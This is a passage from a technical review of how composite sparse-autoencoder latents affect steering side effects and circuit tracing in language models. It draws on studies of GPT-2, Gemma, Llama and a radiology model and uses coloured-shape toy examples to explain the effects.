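| Neurons | 96% | 46% |
| Directions learned for the task | 94% | 93% |

The learned directions show that country and continent are separable in the model at this point. Yet the best SAE changed the continent about half the time, even though the selector could use any set of latents. Composite latents would explain this, since changing a latent that carries both facts changes both. However, Chaudhary and Geiger did not examine the individual latents, and neurons did about as badly. Some of the errors may also come from imperfect reconstruction, which by itself lost 5 per cent of the model's knowledge of these cities with the best SAE and more with the others.

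The gap is smaller in larger models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports a similar test on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with country, continent and language. Averaged over layers, selected SAE latents scored between 49 and 64 per cent, and learned directions scored 8 to 11 points higher. For country, the latents did little better than copying the whole activation, which does not separate the facts.

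### When the extra changes count as errors

A good objection to the Tokyo experiment is that a latent for Paris ought to change every attribute. To make the model treat Tokyo as Paris, an edit must change the country, language, continent and currency together, so one that left Paris in Japan would have failed. By that standard, the latent swap succeeded, and the meta-latent edit produced an incoherent city.

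The swap fails only if the aim is to change one attribute and leave the others alone. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, gives the example of making a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. It averages two scores, one for whether the intended attribute changed and one for whether the others stayed the same. On the four facts in the Tokyo experiment, a swap meant to change only the country would get full marks on the first score and zero on the second.

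*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that a merged latent is an error only relative to a stated target, because a model may itself merge concepts that occur together. *RAVEL* gives some support to this. Every method it tested, including those trained for the task, found most attributes of a city entangled with its continent, and country entangled with language. An edit that changes two entangled attributes may therefore partly reflect how the model organises the facts.

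A latent's label can implicitly narrow the aim of steering to the attribute it names. Steering towards the Paris latent raised the log-probability of "French" from −16.4 to −9.9. Someone who had labelled that latent "French language" could take the rise as confirmation, but if they tested only the language, they would miss that the same intervention also changed the country, the continent and the currency.

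## Side effects of steering in larger models, and their causes

The Tokyo experiment and its successors tracked a few attributes that researchers had picked in advance. They show that steering can change more than a latent's label suggests, but not how often this happens or how often a composite latent is the cause. To measure how often side effects occur, researchers need outputs, such as medical reports, that they can check for unwanted changes of any kind.

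### How often steering changes something else

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, steered MAIRA-2, a model that writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report. Only 288 of their SAE's 16,384 latents scored above 0.75 for automated interpretability, on a scale from 0 to 1. The steering results come from latents with high scores, which looked the most trustworthy.

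The researchers added a latent's decoder direction at every token and compared the steered and unsteered reports for 7,906 X-ray studies. Another language model scored each pair for on-target changes, which relate to the latent's description, and off-target changes, which include any other significant difference.

Off-target changes outnumbered on-target ones. Each latent produced purely on-target changes in at most 11.3 per cent of reports. Steering with a latent for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, produced both on-target and off-target changes in 27.4 per cent of reports. Steering with several other latents produced off-target changes in more than half of the reports and on-target changes in almost none. Across all latents, about 35 per cent of reports did not change.

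The cause of a side effect can be hard to identify. In one example, steering with the effusion latent added a small effusion to a report, as intended, but also changed the likely explanation for a cloudy patch from infection to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung that often accompanies an effusion. A composite latent for effusion and atelectasis would have this effect, but so could a pure effusion direction, because a model that has written "effusion" is more likely to mention the findings that usually go with it. Bouzid and colleagues say that most off-target changes did not reflect such correlations. Many occurred where the original report was vague and the steered one was detailed.

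In another example, the latent's description was about notifying a doctor by telephone. Steering added a pneumothorax (air around the lung) and a second effusion to the report, but no mention of a call. Doctors phone each other about urgent findings such as a pneumothorax, so the latent may combine the call with the usual reasons for it. Or the latent may only detect the phrase about calling and be the wrong one for producing it.

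These rates probably understate on-target success, because a report that already describes an effusion has little room to change. The steering was also strong. If the decoder directions had length 1, as is usual, the steering strength of 10 was about 45 per cent of the average activation's length. The side effects occurred even though the SAE used the nested Matryoshka design, which scored as less composite than an ordinary SAE in the meta-SAE comparison. Bouzid and colleagues list composition among several possible causes and call all of them speculative.

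### Predicting side effects before steering

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) studied 300 latents in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each latent's direction at the last token of texts on which the latent fired strongly, weakly or not at all.

- Stability is how consistently the latent changes the logits, the raw scores behind the model's next-token probabilities. It is the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between the change in each text and the mean change. A value of 1 means that every change lies along the same line.
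- Collateral spread is the number of latents in a later layer's SAE that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

Duan could apply both measures to any latent because neither requires a label, but they don't distinguish wanted from unwanted effects. If the later layers responded in the same way to every text, adding the red-square direction would always raise "red" and "square" together, so a composite latent could have perfect stability despite its side effect. Collateral spread also depends on the later dictionary. If that dictionary were composite, a push towards "red" alone would move the latents for red squares, red circles and red triangles, and count as three changes.

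Duan tried to predict both measures from statistics that need no steering. One was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbours' directions. Another was the direct logit footprint, which is how much the direction would change the logits if it skipped the later layers. The full set of statistics, excluding how strongly the latent fires, predicted how many later latents moved, with rank correlations ranging from 0.38 in Gemma to 0.63 in Llama. How often a latent fires was a much worse predictor.

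To test whether the predictions were useful, Duan ranked latents the predictor had not seen, then steered on new texts with the latents at each end of the ranking. These two groups, labelled "clean" and "messy" in the table, each had between 25 and 32 latents.

| Model | Layers after steering | Mean crowding | Strongest single predictor | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
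| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.39 | crowding | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.37 | logit footprint | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 0.18 | encoder length | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.26 | logit footprint | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.28 |

The latents predicted to be clean were significantly better on both stability and collateral spread in GPT-2 small, only on stability in Pythia, and only on collateral spread in Gemma and Llama. The improvement in Gemma was tiny.

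Crowding is the statistic most relevant to composite latents, because composite latents that share a part have similar directions. In GPT-2 small, crowding had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the number of later latents that moved, or about 22 per cent of the variation in rank. That 22 per cent cannot all be attributed to composite latents, because near-duplicates and latents for related concepts also have similar directions.

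Duan suggests that crowding was the leading predictor in GPT-2 small because its dictionary is more crowded than those for Gemma and Llama, but offers this as context, not as a tested cause. Pythia fits this explanation poorly, because its dictionary is almost as crowded and yet crowding by itself was useless for predicting collateral spread there, though it did predict stability. This is possibly because only one layer of Pythia remained after the steered point, so most of a latent's effect was its direct effect on the logits. In Llama, the decoder directions vary in length, so the same nominal strength produced a larger change with some latents than with others. The logit footprint may partly reflect that difference.

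Steering strength also makes the models harder to compare, because Duan used a strength of 1 in all of them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured typical activation lengths of 772 in a later layer of Gemma 2 2B's chat version and 35 in Llama's. By those figures, Duan's steering was about 0.1 per cent of the activation's length in Gemma and 3 per cent in Llama, which may partly explain the weaker results for Gemma.

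Stability was highest in the model with one layer left after the steered layer, and much lower in those with 13 or 15 left. We can't tell why from four models that also differ in size, dictionary and relative steering strength, but it may be that each further layer gives the text more influence over what a latent does.

### The same latent in different texts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined that influence directly in Gemma 2 2B. They removed one latent's contribution from up to 64 texts in which it was active and recorded how the logits changed in each. Every removal subtracts the same direction, so if the logits change in different directions in different texts, computation after the removal must cause the difference.

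The researchers began with latents from three kinds of SAE that a selector had chosen for changing a city's country. Of the 10,632 latents with enough data, only 25 had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. Another 2,032 (19 per cent) had effects with some simpler structure, usually spanning a few directions. Most of the rest had diffuse effects or were "undefined", meaning they fitted none of the categories. The criteria were strict and left 56 per cent of the latents undefined, so the low count does not mean that nearly all effects were scattered at random.

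They also studied latents that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Three of the 239 cases had a single consistent direction. Copying "apple" and copying "car" require raising different logits, so a latent that helps with copying can do the same job every time and still have no fixed effect on the output.

A composite latent could also produce some of the variation. If a prompt asks about colour, later layers may use mainly the "red" part of a red-square direction, and if it asks about shape, the "square" part. The effects would then span about two directions, which resembles the structured 19 per cent. But the effects of a latent for a single concept could also vary with the prompt. A latent for France alone, for example, could raise "French" after one question and "Paris" after another. A researcher would have to steer with the parts separately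 to tell these cases apart.

### What a label predicts, and what strength adds

Researchers often check a latent's label by steering at a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this check covers one cell of a larger "steering grid". The grid has a column for each strength and rows for one latent, several latents together, and random directions that disturb the activation by the same amount.

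The clearest example is a latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B whose label mentions disclaimers about being an AI and comparisons with humans. Without steering, 97.2 per cent of answers to introspective questions included a disclaimer. Steering at a strength of −200, about a quarter of the typical activation length, reduced this to 61.1 per cent, but it also raised the share of answers in a collective "we" voice from 5.6 to 100 per cent. The text remained fluent, with almost normal variety in vocabulary, so the change was not a breakdown caused by excessive strength.

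The label correctly describes when this latent fires, but nobody could have predicted the "we" voice from it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label doesn't describe what the latent's direction causes. The latent may be composite, or later layers may respond differently to an unusually low value. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations or measure how common such cases are. They screened 50 latents in Qwen3-1.7B under rules fixed in advance and found no other clean case, partly because steering strong enough to change that model's voice had already degraded its text.

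Steering with random directions shows how much damage comes from strength alone. At a strength of −1,000, one Qwen latent reduced the variety of words to 65 per cent of normal, and random directions that disturbed the activation equally had the same effect. Without that comparison, a researcher might have attributed the damage to the latent's content, although almost any disturbance of that size would cause it.

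Other damage did depend on the direction. Suppressing three latents together at −500 sometimes made the model write recipes and instructions with meaningless codes in place of content. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of matched size. Five other sets of three latents, also matched for size, produced no such codes in 360 answers, although they damaged the text in other ways. Suppressing any one of the original three at −500 had not impaired ordinary tasks, so tests on single latents would not have revealed the problem.

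### Whether the effects of latents add up

If later layers only added up what each latent writes, the effect of a combination of latents would equal the sum of their separate effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, kept a random subset, removed the rest, and measured the response on a task such as subject–verb agreement. They repeated this for 384 subsets, fitted an additive model to 256 of them and tested its predictions on the other 128.

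Their main measure, the additivity residual, is the share of variation in the response that the best additive model leaves unexplained. Suppose that two latents each raise a score by 1 when kept alone. If keeping both raises it by 2, the residual is 0. If keeping both raises it by 3, the four possible responses are 0, 1, 1 and 3, and their variance is 1.19. The interaction, 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, contributes 1/16 to that variance, so the residual is only about 5 per cent, even though the joint effect is 50 per cent larger than the sum of the separate effects.

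For latents already active in a prompt, the additive model's ranking of unseen subsets had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking across three models and six tasks. Allowing for interactions between pairs raised this to 0.996. In Mistral 7B, the median residual on subject–verb agreement was only 0.022.

The results for steering were different. Ma and colleagues took 16 latents that other researchers had published for steering Llama 3.1 8B, added their directions in 1,024 combinations, and measured the overall response on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The additive model left 64 per cent of the variation unexplained and had a ranking correlation of 0.59. Including pairs reduced the unexplained variation to 39 per cent and raised the correlation to 0.78. Steering adds directions that the text did not itself produce, perhaps many at once, so it can move the activation into a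 range where the later layers respond less simply. Consistent with this, when the researchers halved the size of the contributions they removed in the first experiment, the residual fell in eight of nine settings.

These results are compatible with the work on different texts, because the later layers can respond almost additively to modest changes within one prompt while the response to a given direction differs between prompts. An unexpected result in a new text therefore does not by itself show that latents interacted.

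The measure also helps with composite latents, but only when the residual is zero. Ma and colleagues prove that the residual is zero for any decoder directions, including composite ones, if the later computation is linear apart from a constant over the range tested. A side effect that occurs when the residual is zero therefore cannot come from interactions in later layers, so its likely source is the direction itself or how the model reads it.

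A decoder may be composite even when the residual is high. As a control, the researchers mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new ones with the same total. The median residual rose in all 18 combinations of model and task, from 0.022 to 0.120 in the Mistral example. The mixtures were random and could include negative amounts, so they were not much like red squares. Still, the result suggests that packing several concepts into one unit can itself make effects less additive.

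### An experiment that would separate the causes

A direct test would split the steering vector into its parts. Suppose that the vector is s = w + u, where w is the wanted part ("red") and u the unwanted part ("square"), and let h be the model's tendency to mention squares. The side effect is then exactly

h(x + s) − h(x) = [h(x + w) − h(x)] + [h(x + u) − h(x)] + I

where I is the interaction, or whatever remains after adding the two separate effects. Suppose that the full vector raises h by 1.0, while "red" alone raises it by 0.1 and "square" alone by 0.7. The unwanted part of the decoder direction then accounts for 70 per cent of the side effect. Another 10 per cent comes from the way the model responds to "red" itself, and 20 per cent from the interaction.

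Further comparisons would deal with the other explanations.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Composite decoder | Steer with the unwanted part alone | Most of the side effect appears |
| Later layers combine effects | Compare the full vector with the sum of its parts | The two differ substantially |
| Steering is too strong | Use random directions of the same length, and lower strengths | Random directions do similar damage, which fades at lower strengths |
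| Wrong latent | Steer with other latents that match the concept | Another latent gives the wanted change with fewer side effects |

The causes can overlap, so the comparisons would have to use the same latents, texts and strengths. Finding w and u is the difficult step. A meta-SAE can suggest parts, but those parts may themselves be composite. Directions trained on examples, such as those that separated a city's country from its continent in GPT-2 small, have a clearer meaning but require a suitable data set.

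Chanin and colleagues made this kind of comparison for one latent, "short", when they edited its direction. None of the larger steering studies described above both scores latents for how composite they are and measures their side effects. These studies show that side effects are common and that steering strength and later layers contribute to them, but they don't estimate the share that composite latents cause.

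### Choosing latents and fitting vectors

Someone steering a model may not need to know what causes the side effects if a better choice of latent or vector avoids them without retraining the dictionary. One approach is to choose latents by their effect on the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite a 2025 finding by Arad and colleagues that latents which respond clearly to an input concept rarely affect the output as clearly. Arad and colleagues estimate that effect with an "output score" based on changes in next-token predictions.

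Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the output score as one step in selecting latents for Gemma 2 9B. They also matched latents to topics using posts from the Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and kept the 50 best matches. For each match, they tried 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions. They evaluated the results with AxBench, a benchmark on which SAE steering had earlier done worse than simple methods.

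With this selection, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, and matched it for topics from several forums. It clearly improved on the earlier SAE results but still performed worse than prompting the model to discuss the topic. The output score helped only modestly. Latents chosen by the topic match alone steered better than random ones, even when both groups kept their original labels.

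The topic match may help because it penalises some composite latents. A latent scores well if it fires on most posts about a topic and on few others. On the standard version of the score, F1, a latent for red squares would get only 0.5 as a detector of "red" because it misses two-thirds of red objects, while a pure "red" latent would get 1. However, the match cannot detect combinations that always occur together.

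AxBench measures side effects only indirectly. Its judge rates fluency, adherence to the instruction and inclusion of the topic from 0 to 2, and the overall score is zero if any rating is zero. An answer that includes both the requested topic and an unrequested one could still get full marks. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

Researchers can also start from the desired effect and work back to a steering vector. SAE-TS, a 2024 method by Chalnev and colleagues, learns how changes to a model's activations alter the activity of SAE latents, according to *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026). Researchers can then look for a vector predicted to have the desired effects, instead of assuming that a latent's decoder direction will have them.

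Morise's own method measures how often each latent fires on examples of the desired text, then builds a vector that should bring the model closer to that pattern. It limits how far the vector may move the model from a broader set of texts. Morise used it to make Llama 3.1 8B ask particular kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about consequences or alternatives. At the best strength, four of the seven kinds appeared in more than 90 per cent of outputs, and the least frequent appeared in about 60 per cent. In Gemma 2 9B, the method beat a prompt on five of the seven kinds, and its text scored close to full marks for fluency and format. In both models, raising the strength far enough made the text worse.

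The limit on drift addresses side effects more directly than AxBench does, but it depends on the dictionary. A vector that makes the red-square latent fire on a red circle has to add "square", however carefully it is fitted. The fit would favour colour over shape only if the target pattern also included other red latents.

Combining related latents can also improve steering. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) started with the latents that best distinguish texts with and without the desired behaviour. They then added other fairly high-ranking latents with similar decoder directions, giving closer neighbours more weight. They tested this with four existing ways of ranking latents, in two models and on three tasks. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, and fluency barely changed. The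 largest gain was in making Llama 2 7B less toxic, where success rose from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent, but in one case the gain was only 0.02 points.

The coloured shapes suggest why adding neighbours could also reduce side effects. Take the red-square latent and add the red-circle and red-triangle latents at half weight, since each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it. Leaving out the common factor of 1/√2, the sum is

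2 v_red + v_square + 0.5 v_circle + 0.5 v_triangle

The unwanted part is now 0.61 times as long as the wanted part, whereas the two are equally long in the red-square latent alone. But the blue-square and green-square latents are equally close neighbours, and including them at the same weight would strengthen "square" as much as "red", so the method relies on the initial ranking to exclude them. Liu and colleagues' main comparison measured success and fluency, not off-target effects, so it does not show whether the method reduces those effects with real latents.

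## How composite latents change which concepts a circuit appears to connect

Steering changes a latent and measures the model's output. Circuit analysis tries to identify which latents were active, which later ones they influenced, and how that led to the output. Composite latents cause a different kind of error in circuit analysis than in steering, because a circuit diagram can connect the wrong concepts even when every number in it is right.

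### How researchers draw a circuit

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP is the difficult part to trace because the strength of a connection between an SAE latent before it and one after it changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues developed their transcoders to avoid this problem. When a transcoder replaces the MLP, the direct connection between two latents is the product of a factor that depends on the input and a weight that does not.

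Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this idea to attribution graphs for whole prompts. The nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied the method to a model that handles images as well as text. In a simplified version of their notation, the edge from a source latent s to a target latent t is

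edge = a_s · w, where w = d_s · (J e_t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s is its decoder direction and e_t is the target's encoder weights. The matrix J represents the layers in between. To keep J constant, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and the model's internal rescaling at the values they take on that prompt. If the source and target are at the same token and J changes nothing, w is the dot product of the source's decoder and the target's encoder.

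The edges into a latent add up to its input before the activation threshold, apart from constants such as the encoder's bias. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that these direct effects are exact but leave out a latent's influence on where the model attends. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, adds a way to break down attention too.

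Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.

### Counting the edges

Suppose a model represents objects that are either red or blue and either square or circular, again with perpendicular directions of length 1. One later component reads only colour, with input weights v_red − v_blue, so red raises its input and blue lowers it. Another reads only shape, with input weights v_square − v_circle. The table gives the weight w from each latent in a factored and a composite dictionary.

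| Latent | Weight to colour component | Weight to shape component |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | −1 | 0 |
| Square | 0 | 1 |
| Circle | 0 | −1 |
| Red square | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Red circle | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Blue square | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Blue circle | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The factored dictionary has 4 edges and the composite one has 8. With m colours and n shapes, the factored dictionary has m + n edges and the composite one has 2mn, so ten colours and ten shapes give 20 and 200 edges. Adding ten textures and a component that reads texture would raise the counts to 30 and 3,000.

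This growth is not visible on a single prompt. If the prompt describes a red square, the factored graph has two active latents with one edge each. The composite graph looks simpler because it has one active latent, "red square", with an edge to each component. The edges are equally strong in both graphs. The composite latent's activation of 1.41 multiplied by its weight of 0.71 gives an edge of 1, the same as for the "red" latent.

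Generalising across prompts takes more data when the latents are composite. Ten prompts, each with a new colour and a new shape, reveal all 20 edges of the factored circuit, but revealing the whole composite circuit takes 100 prompts. Averaging over prompts doesn't solve this. Ameisen and colleagues describe an average that counts a source's contribution only where the target is active. If all 100 pairings are equally common, this average is 0.1 for the edge from "red" to a component it excites, and 0.01 for each of the edges from the ten composite latents that include red. Those ten edges have the same total influence as the "red" edge, but a cut-off of 0.05 would keep the "red" edge and delete all ten.

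### What a researcher might wrongly conclude

On the red-square prompt, the composite graph has an edge from "red square" to the colour component. The whole edge comes from the red part of the latent's decoder direction, because the component does not respond to the square part. Anyone who takes the label literally will wrongly think that shape matters to this component, and might expect a red circle to affect it less.

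Dunefsky and colleagues also warn against drawing general conclusions from one input. If a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent on one text, a researcher still doesn't know whether a latent for English surnames would activate it too. Transcoders help because the researcher can look up the weight from a latent that was not active. In the coloured-shapes example, the equal weights from "red square" and "red circle" show that the colour component doesn't depend on shape, but the prompt's graph doesn't include the "red circle" latent.

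Zeroing the "red square" latent removes the input to both the colour and shape components, which can seem to confirm that they depend on a shared mechanism. In the factored dictionary, zeroing "red" affects only the colour component, and zeroing "square" affects only the shape component. The apparent link arises because the composite latent combines two variables that the model represents separately.

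Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of latents on a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays. Suppressing either the group for Jordan or the group for sport strongly affected the answer "basketball" but had a comparatively small effect on the other group. They concluded that the two groups act along parallel paths. If one latent near the end of the prompt had combined "Michael Jordan" with "question about sport", suppressing it would have blocked both paths, and the two paths would have looked like one.

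A composite latent in a later layer can also look like an "and" gate in the circuit graph. Suppose the earlier dictionary is factored and the later one contains a red-square latent with the encoder described at the start, √2 (v_red + v_square) with a bias of −√2. The earlier "red" and "square" latents each contribute 1.41 to its input. Together they exceed the threshold, but either one alone only reaches it, so the red-square latent fires only when both are active.

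The model may never have computed an "and" of colour and shape. It may have carried both forward unchanged, or an MLP may have processed each one independently. In either case, the "and" exists only in the dictionary's encoder. The graph cannot show whether this happened. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another, but not the function that relates them.

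One way to check is to compare what the MLP writes for four objects. If g is its output, the quantity to compute is

g(red square) − g(red circle) − g(blue square) + g(blue circle)

This sum is zero if the MLP handles colour and shape separately, because each colour and each shape appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A nonzero result means the MLP's output depends on the combination of colour and shape. The graph for a single prompt supplies only one of the four terms.

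### When the combination is real

Some computations have to combine concepts. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59, they found latents for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. These fed into latents for sums ending in 5. This step has to use both final digits because neither alone determines the sum's final digit.

The four-way comparison distinguishes this case from the coloured shapes. The sums 6 + 9, 6 + 8, 7 + 9 and 7 + 8 end in 5, 4, 6 and 5. If the model has a direction for each final digit, the comparison gives 2v₅ − v₄ − v₆, which is zero only if v₅ is exactly midway between v₄ and v₆.

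Ameisen and colleagues also explain why a latent for "sum is 5" cannot be computed in one step. The latent's input before the threshold is the sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If the latent is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the inputs for the two pairs of cases add up to the same total. The network therefore needs an intermediate layer of latents for particular combinations. Ameisen and colleagues call these lookup-table latents and attribute them to the architecture that the model and the transcoder share.

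Even here, when Ameisen and colleagues relied on ordinary text examples, they mistook a "6 plus 9" latent for a "sum ends in 5" latent because of what came after it in those examples. That label would have placed the answer in the graph one step before the model computed it. They could correct the mistake because they could plot the latent's activity over every pair of two-digit numbers, a complete check that few other subjects allow.

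### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq argued in 2025 that this problem affects any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation. Researchers use "features" for two things, and they distinguished features of the activations, which compactly describe the statistical patterns at a layer, from features of the model, which are the units in which its own computations are organised. They suggested identifying features of the model by looking for the decomposition that gives the simplest causal graph, with the fewest edges. In the example with ten colours and ten shapes, that would favour the factored dictionary, with 20 edges instead of 200.

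A meta-SAE cannot show whether later components read colour and shape separately or together, and neither can an SAE trained on a single layer. If two models had identical early layers and differed only in how later layers used colour and shape, the same training run on an early layer would produce the same dictionary for both.

Chughtai and Bushnaq gave other examples that don't involve combinations. In one, a model receives two numbers, x and y, which always lie on a complicated curve in the data. The model treats them as independent and never uses the curve. A dictionary trained on its activations may still devote latents to pieces of the curve, because doing so describes the data well. In another, ten neurons jointly approximate x². The next layer uses only one direction in the space of their activations, but a decomposition of those activations need not single out that direction.

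Chughtai and Bushnaq saw transcoders as a step in the right direction but accepted that standard ones would have similar problems. A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP's output, not to capture how later layers use it, and its sparsity penalty favours composite latents just as an SAE's does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) offers some experimental support for the wider concern, finding that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without bringing the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's.

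Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that the sparsest description of a layer need not be the one the model uses, so sparsity can't serve as evidence of what the model uses. In reply to critics, they said this does not show that SAEs always learn combinations, or that every combination is wrong. They recommended using information from several layers, or from the model's weights, an approach that Bushnaq and colleagues later pursued.

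### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

In the coloured-shapes example, the factored dictionary is clearly better for tracing the two components, but Bushnaq proposed a case in which no single dictionary suits every component. A model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activation space. Fifty directions in that subspace represent attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal's direction is a particular mixture of them. Some components read an animal, for example to recall a fact about elephants. Others read an attribute, for example to infer that a furry animal could trigger an allergy. The component that reads "size" might also read the size of houses and economies.

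The table counts the possible edges into one component of each type, ignoring small overlaps between different animals.

| Dictionary | Edges into a component that reads "elephant" | Edges into a component that reads "size" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50 attributes | 50 | 1 |
| Both, at half strength | 51 | 1,001 |

If a dictionary has a latent for each animal, the component that reads "size" has an edge from every animal latent. The graph for a prompt about an elephant shows only the edge from "elephant", and the graph for a prompt about a mouse shows only the edge from "mouse". A researcher comparing the two graphs might think they had found two pieces of animal knowledge, when both prompts used the same general component.

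A dictionary of attributes has the opposite problem. If an elephant's direction has length 1 and is spread evenly over the fifty attributes, each attribute has a strength of about 0.14. Each supplies about 2 per cent (0.14 × 0.14) of the input to the component that reads "elephant". Yang and colleagues prune edges below a fixed cut-off. A cut-off of 5 per cent would remove all fifty edges and leave the component with no apparent cause.

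Including all 1,050 latents does not solve the problem. The animal latents alone reconstruct the whole activation, and so do the attribute latents, so using both sets at full strength would double it. Using both at half strength gives the correct reconstruction, but then no latent's activation equals the quantity that a component reads. The component that reads "elephant" gets half of its input from the "elephant" latent and half from the fifty attribute latents.

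Sparse training would favour animal latents, because representing an elephant takes either one animal latent with an activation of 1 or fifty attribute latents whose activations total about 7. Each animal latent is composite, since its direction is a mixture of attributes, but some components use it as a unit. Being able to decompose a latent is therefore not enough to show that the circuit should be redrawn with its parts.

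### Whether a dictionary can hold both

Several researchers objected that "elephant" in Bushnaq's model is only a set of typical attributes, not really a separate concept, so the model could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. A more realistic model would give each animal its own direction, separate from its attributes. It could then represent a small pink elephant as "elephant" plus "small" plus "pink", and a dictionary could include both animals and attributes without counting anything twice.

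A tidy dictionary can exist, but training might not find it. Suppose the model represents an ordinary elephant by its own label direction together with fifty typical attributes. The tidy dictionary needs 51 active latents to represent it. A dictionary with one latent for the whole typical elephant needs only that one, and can represent a small pink elephant by adding two corrections. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, in which the component that reads "size" still has an edge from every animal's latent.

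Bushnaq replied that separate labels would not remove the difficulty. He suggested a version with 100 dimensions, half for attributes and half for arbitrary labels, and expected the same problem there, though he said he ought to check this. The tidy dictionary gives a simple graph if later components read only the label, but "elephant" again has dozens of small edges if they read the typical attributes as well.

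### What later layers can reveal

Other critics accepted that latents may combine concepts but doubted that this does much harm. If "red square" and "red circle" have the same effect on a later component, a researcher can add up their effects and recover the effect of red. With ten colours and ten shapes, the 100 weights into a component that depends only on colour take at most ten values, one for each colour, repeated across the shapes. A researcher can use this pattern to separate colour from shape, even though no latent represents a colour alone.

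In a real example from the arithmetic circuits, Ameisen and colleagues looked at connections across prompts and found that latents for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from both the "6 plus 9" and the "7 plus 8" latents. The later latents show that these combinations share a property, which is that their sums end in 5.

Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence would work for a model's raw neurons. The neurons also contain all the information, and a researcher could in principle work out the right units from what later layers do with them. But a dictionary is supposed to identify those units, and decomposing one layer's activations hasn't done that if a researcher must still analyse the later layers to find them. The critics' best response is that a person can at least see which concepts to look for from a latent labelled "red square", but usually can't from a list of neuron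 activations.

How well the recovery works in practice depends on the later dictionary. The coloured-shapes example has a component that reads colour alone, but the targets in an attribution graph are mostly latents, which may also be composite. Suppose the dictionaries before and after a layer each have 100 composite latents, and the layer passes colour and shape on unchanged. With the encoder used above, "red square" connects to the later "red square" with weight 2, and to each of the 18 later latents that share one of its concepts, such as "red circle", with weight 1. That makes 1,900 connections, compared with 20 between two factored dictionaries. If each text describes one object, 1,800 of them link latents that are never active together.

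Researchers call such connections interference. Ameisen and colleagues found many in their cross-layer transcoder, where a latent can write to every later layer. Several of the largest weights from a latent for naming games connected it to latents with no clear relation to games. Weighting the connections by how often latents were active together made the list easier to interpret, but it also made some tiny weights much larger. Apart from a few successes such as arithmetic, they found the connections between latents hard to understand across prompts. Composite latents would add to the interference, but overlapping directions also cause it when every latent represents a single concept, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

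### Choosing a level of description

The remaining reply is that no single level of description has to be the right one. A person may want to know that a model represented Einstein, or that it represented a German physicist, and both can be true. Ameisen and colleagues agree that useful concepts exist at several levels of abstraction, but say a flat dictionary captures them poorly. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents from larger transcoders tended to be more specific. These latents may combine "say 'during'" with a type of context, though they could also be narrower versions of one concept.

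One workaround is to group latents by hand into "supernodes". On a prompt about an invented organisation called the National Digital Analytics Group, three latents responded to "Digital" in different contexts. Completing the acronym depended only on the word starting with D, so the researchers treated the three latents as one node.

Grouping works less well for composite latents. To build a "red" node, a researcher would group "red square" with "red circle", but "red square" also belongs in a "square" node. Putting it in only one node loses a connection, and putting it in both counts its activation twice unless the researcher divides each of its edges between the two concepts. On a single prompt, only one of the latents is active, so the researcher has nothing to group.

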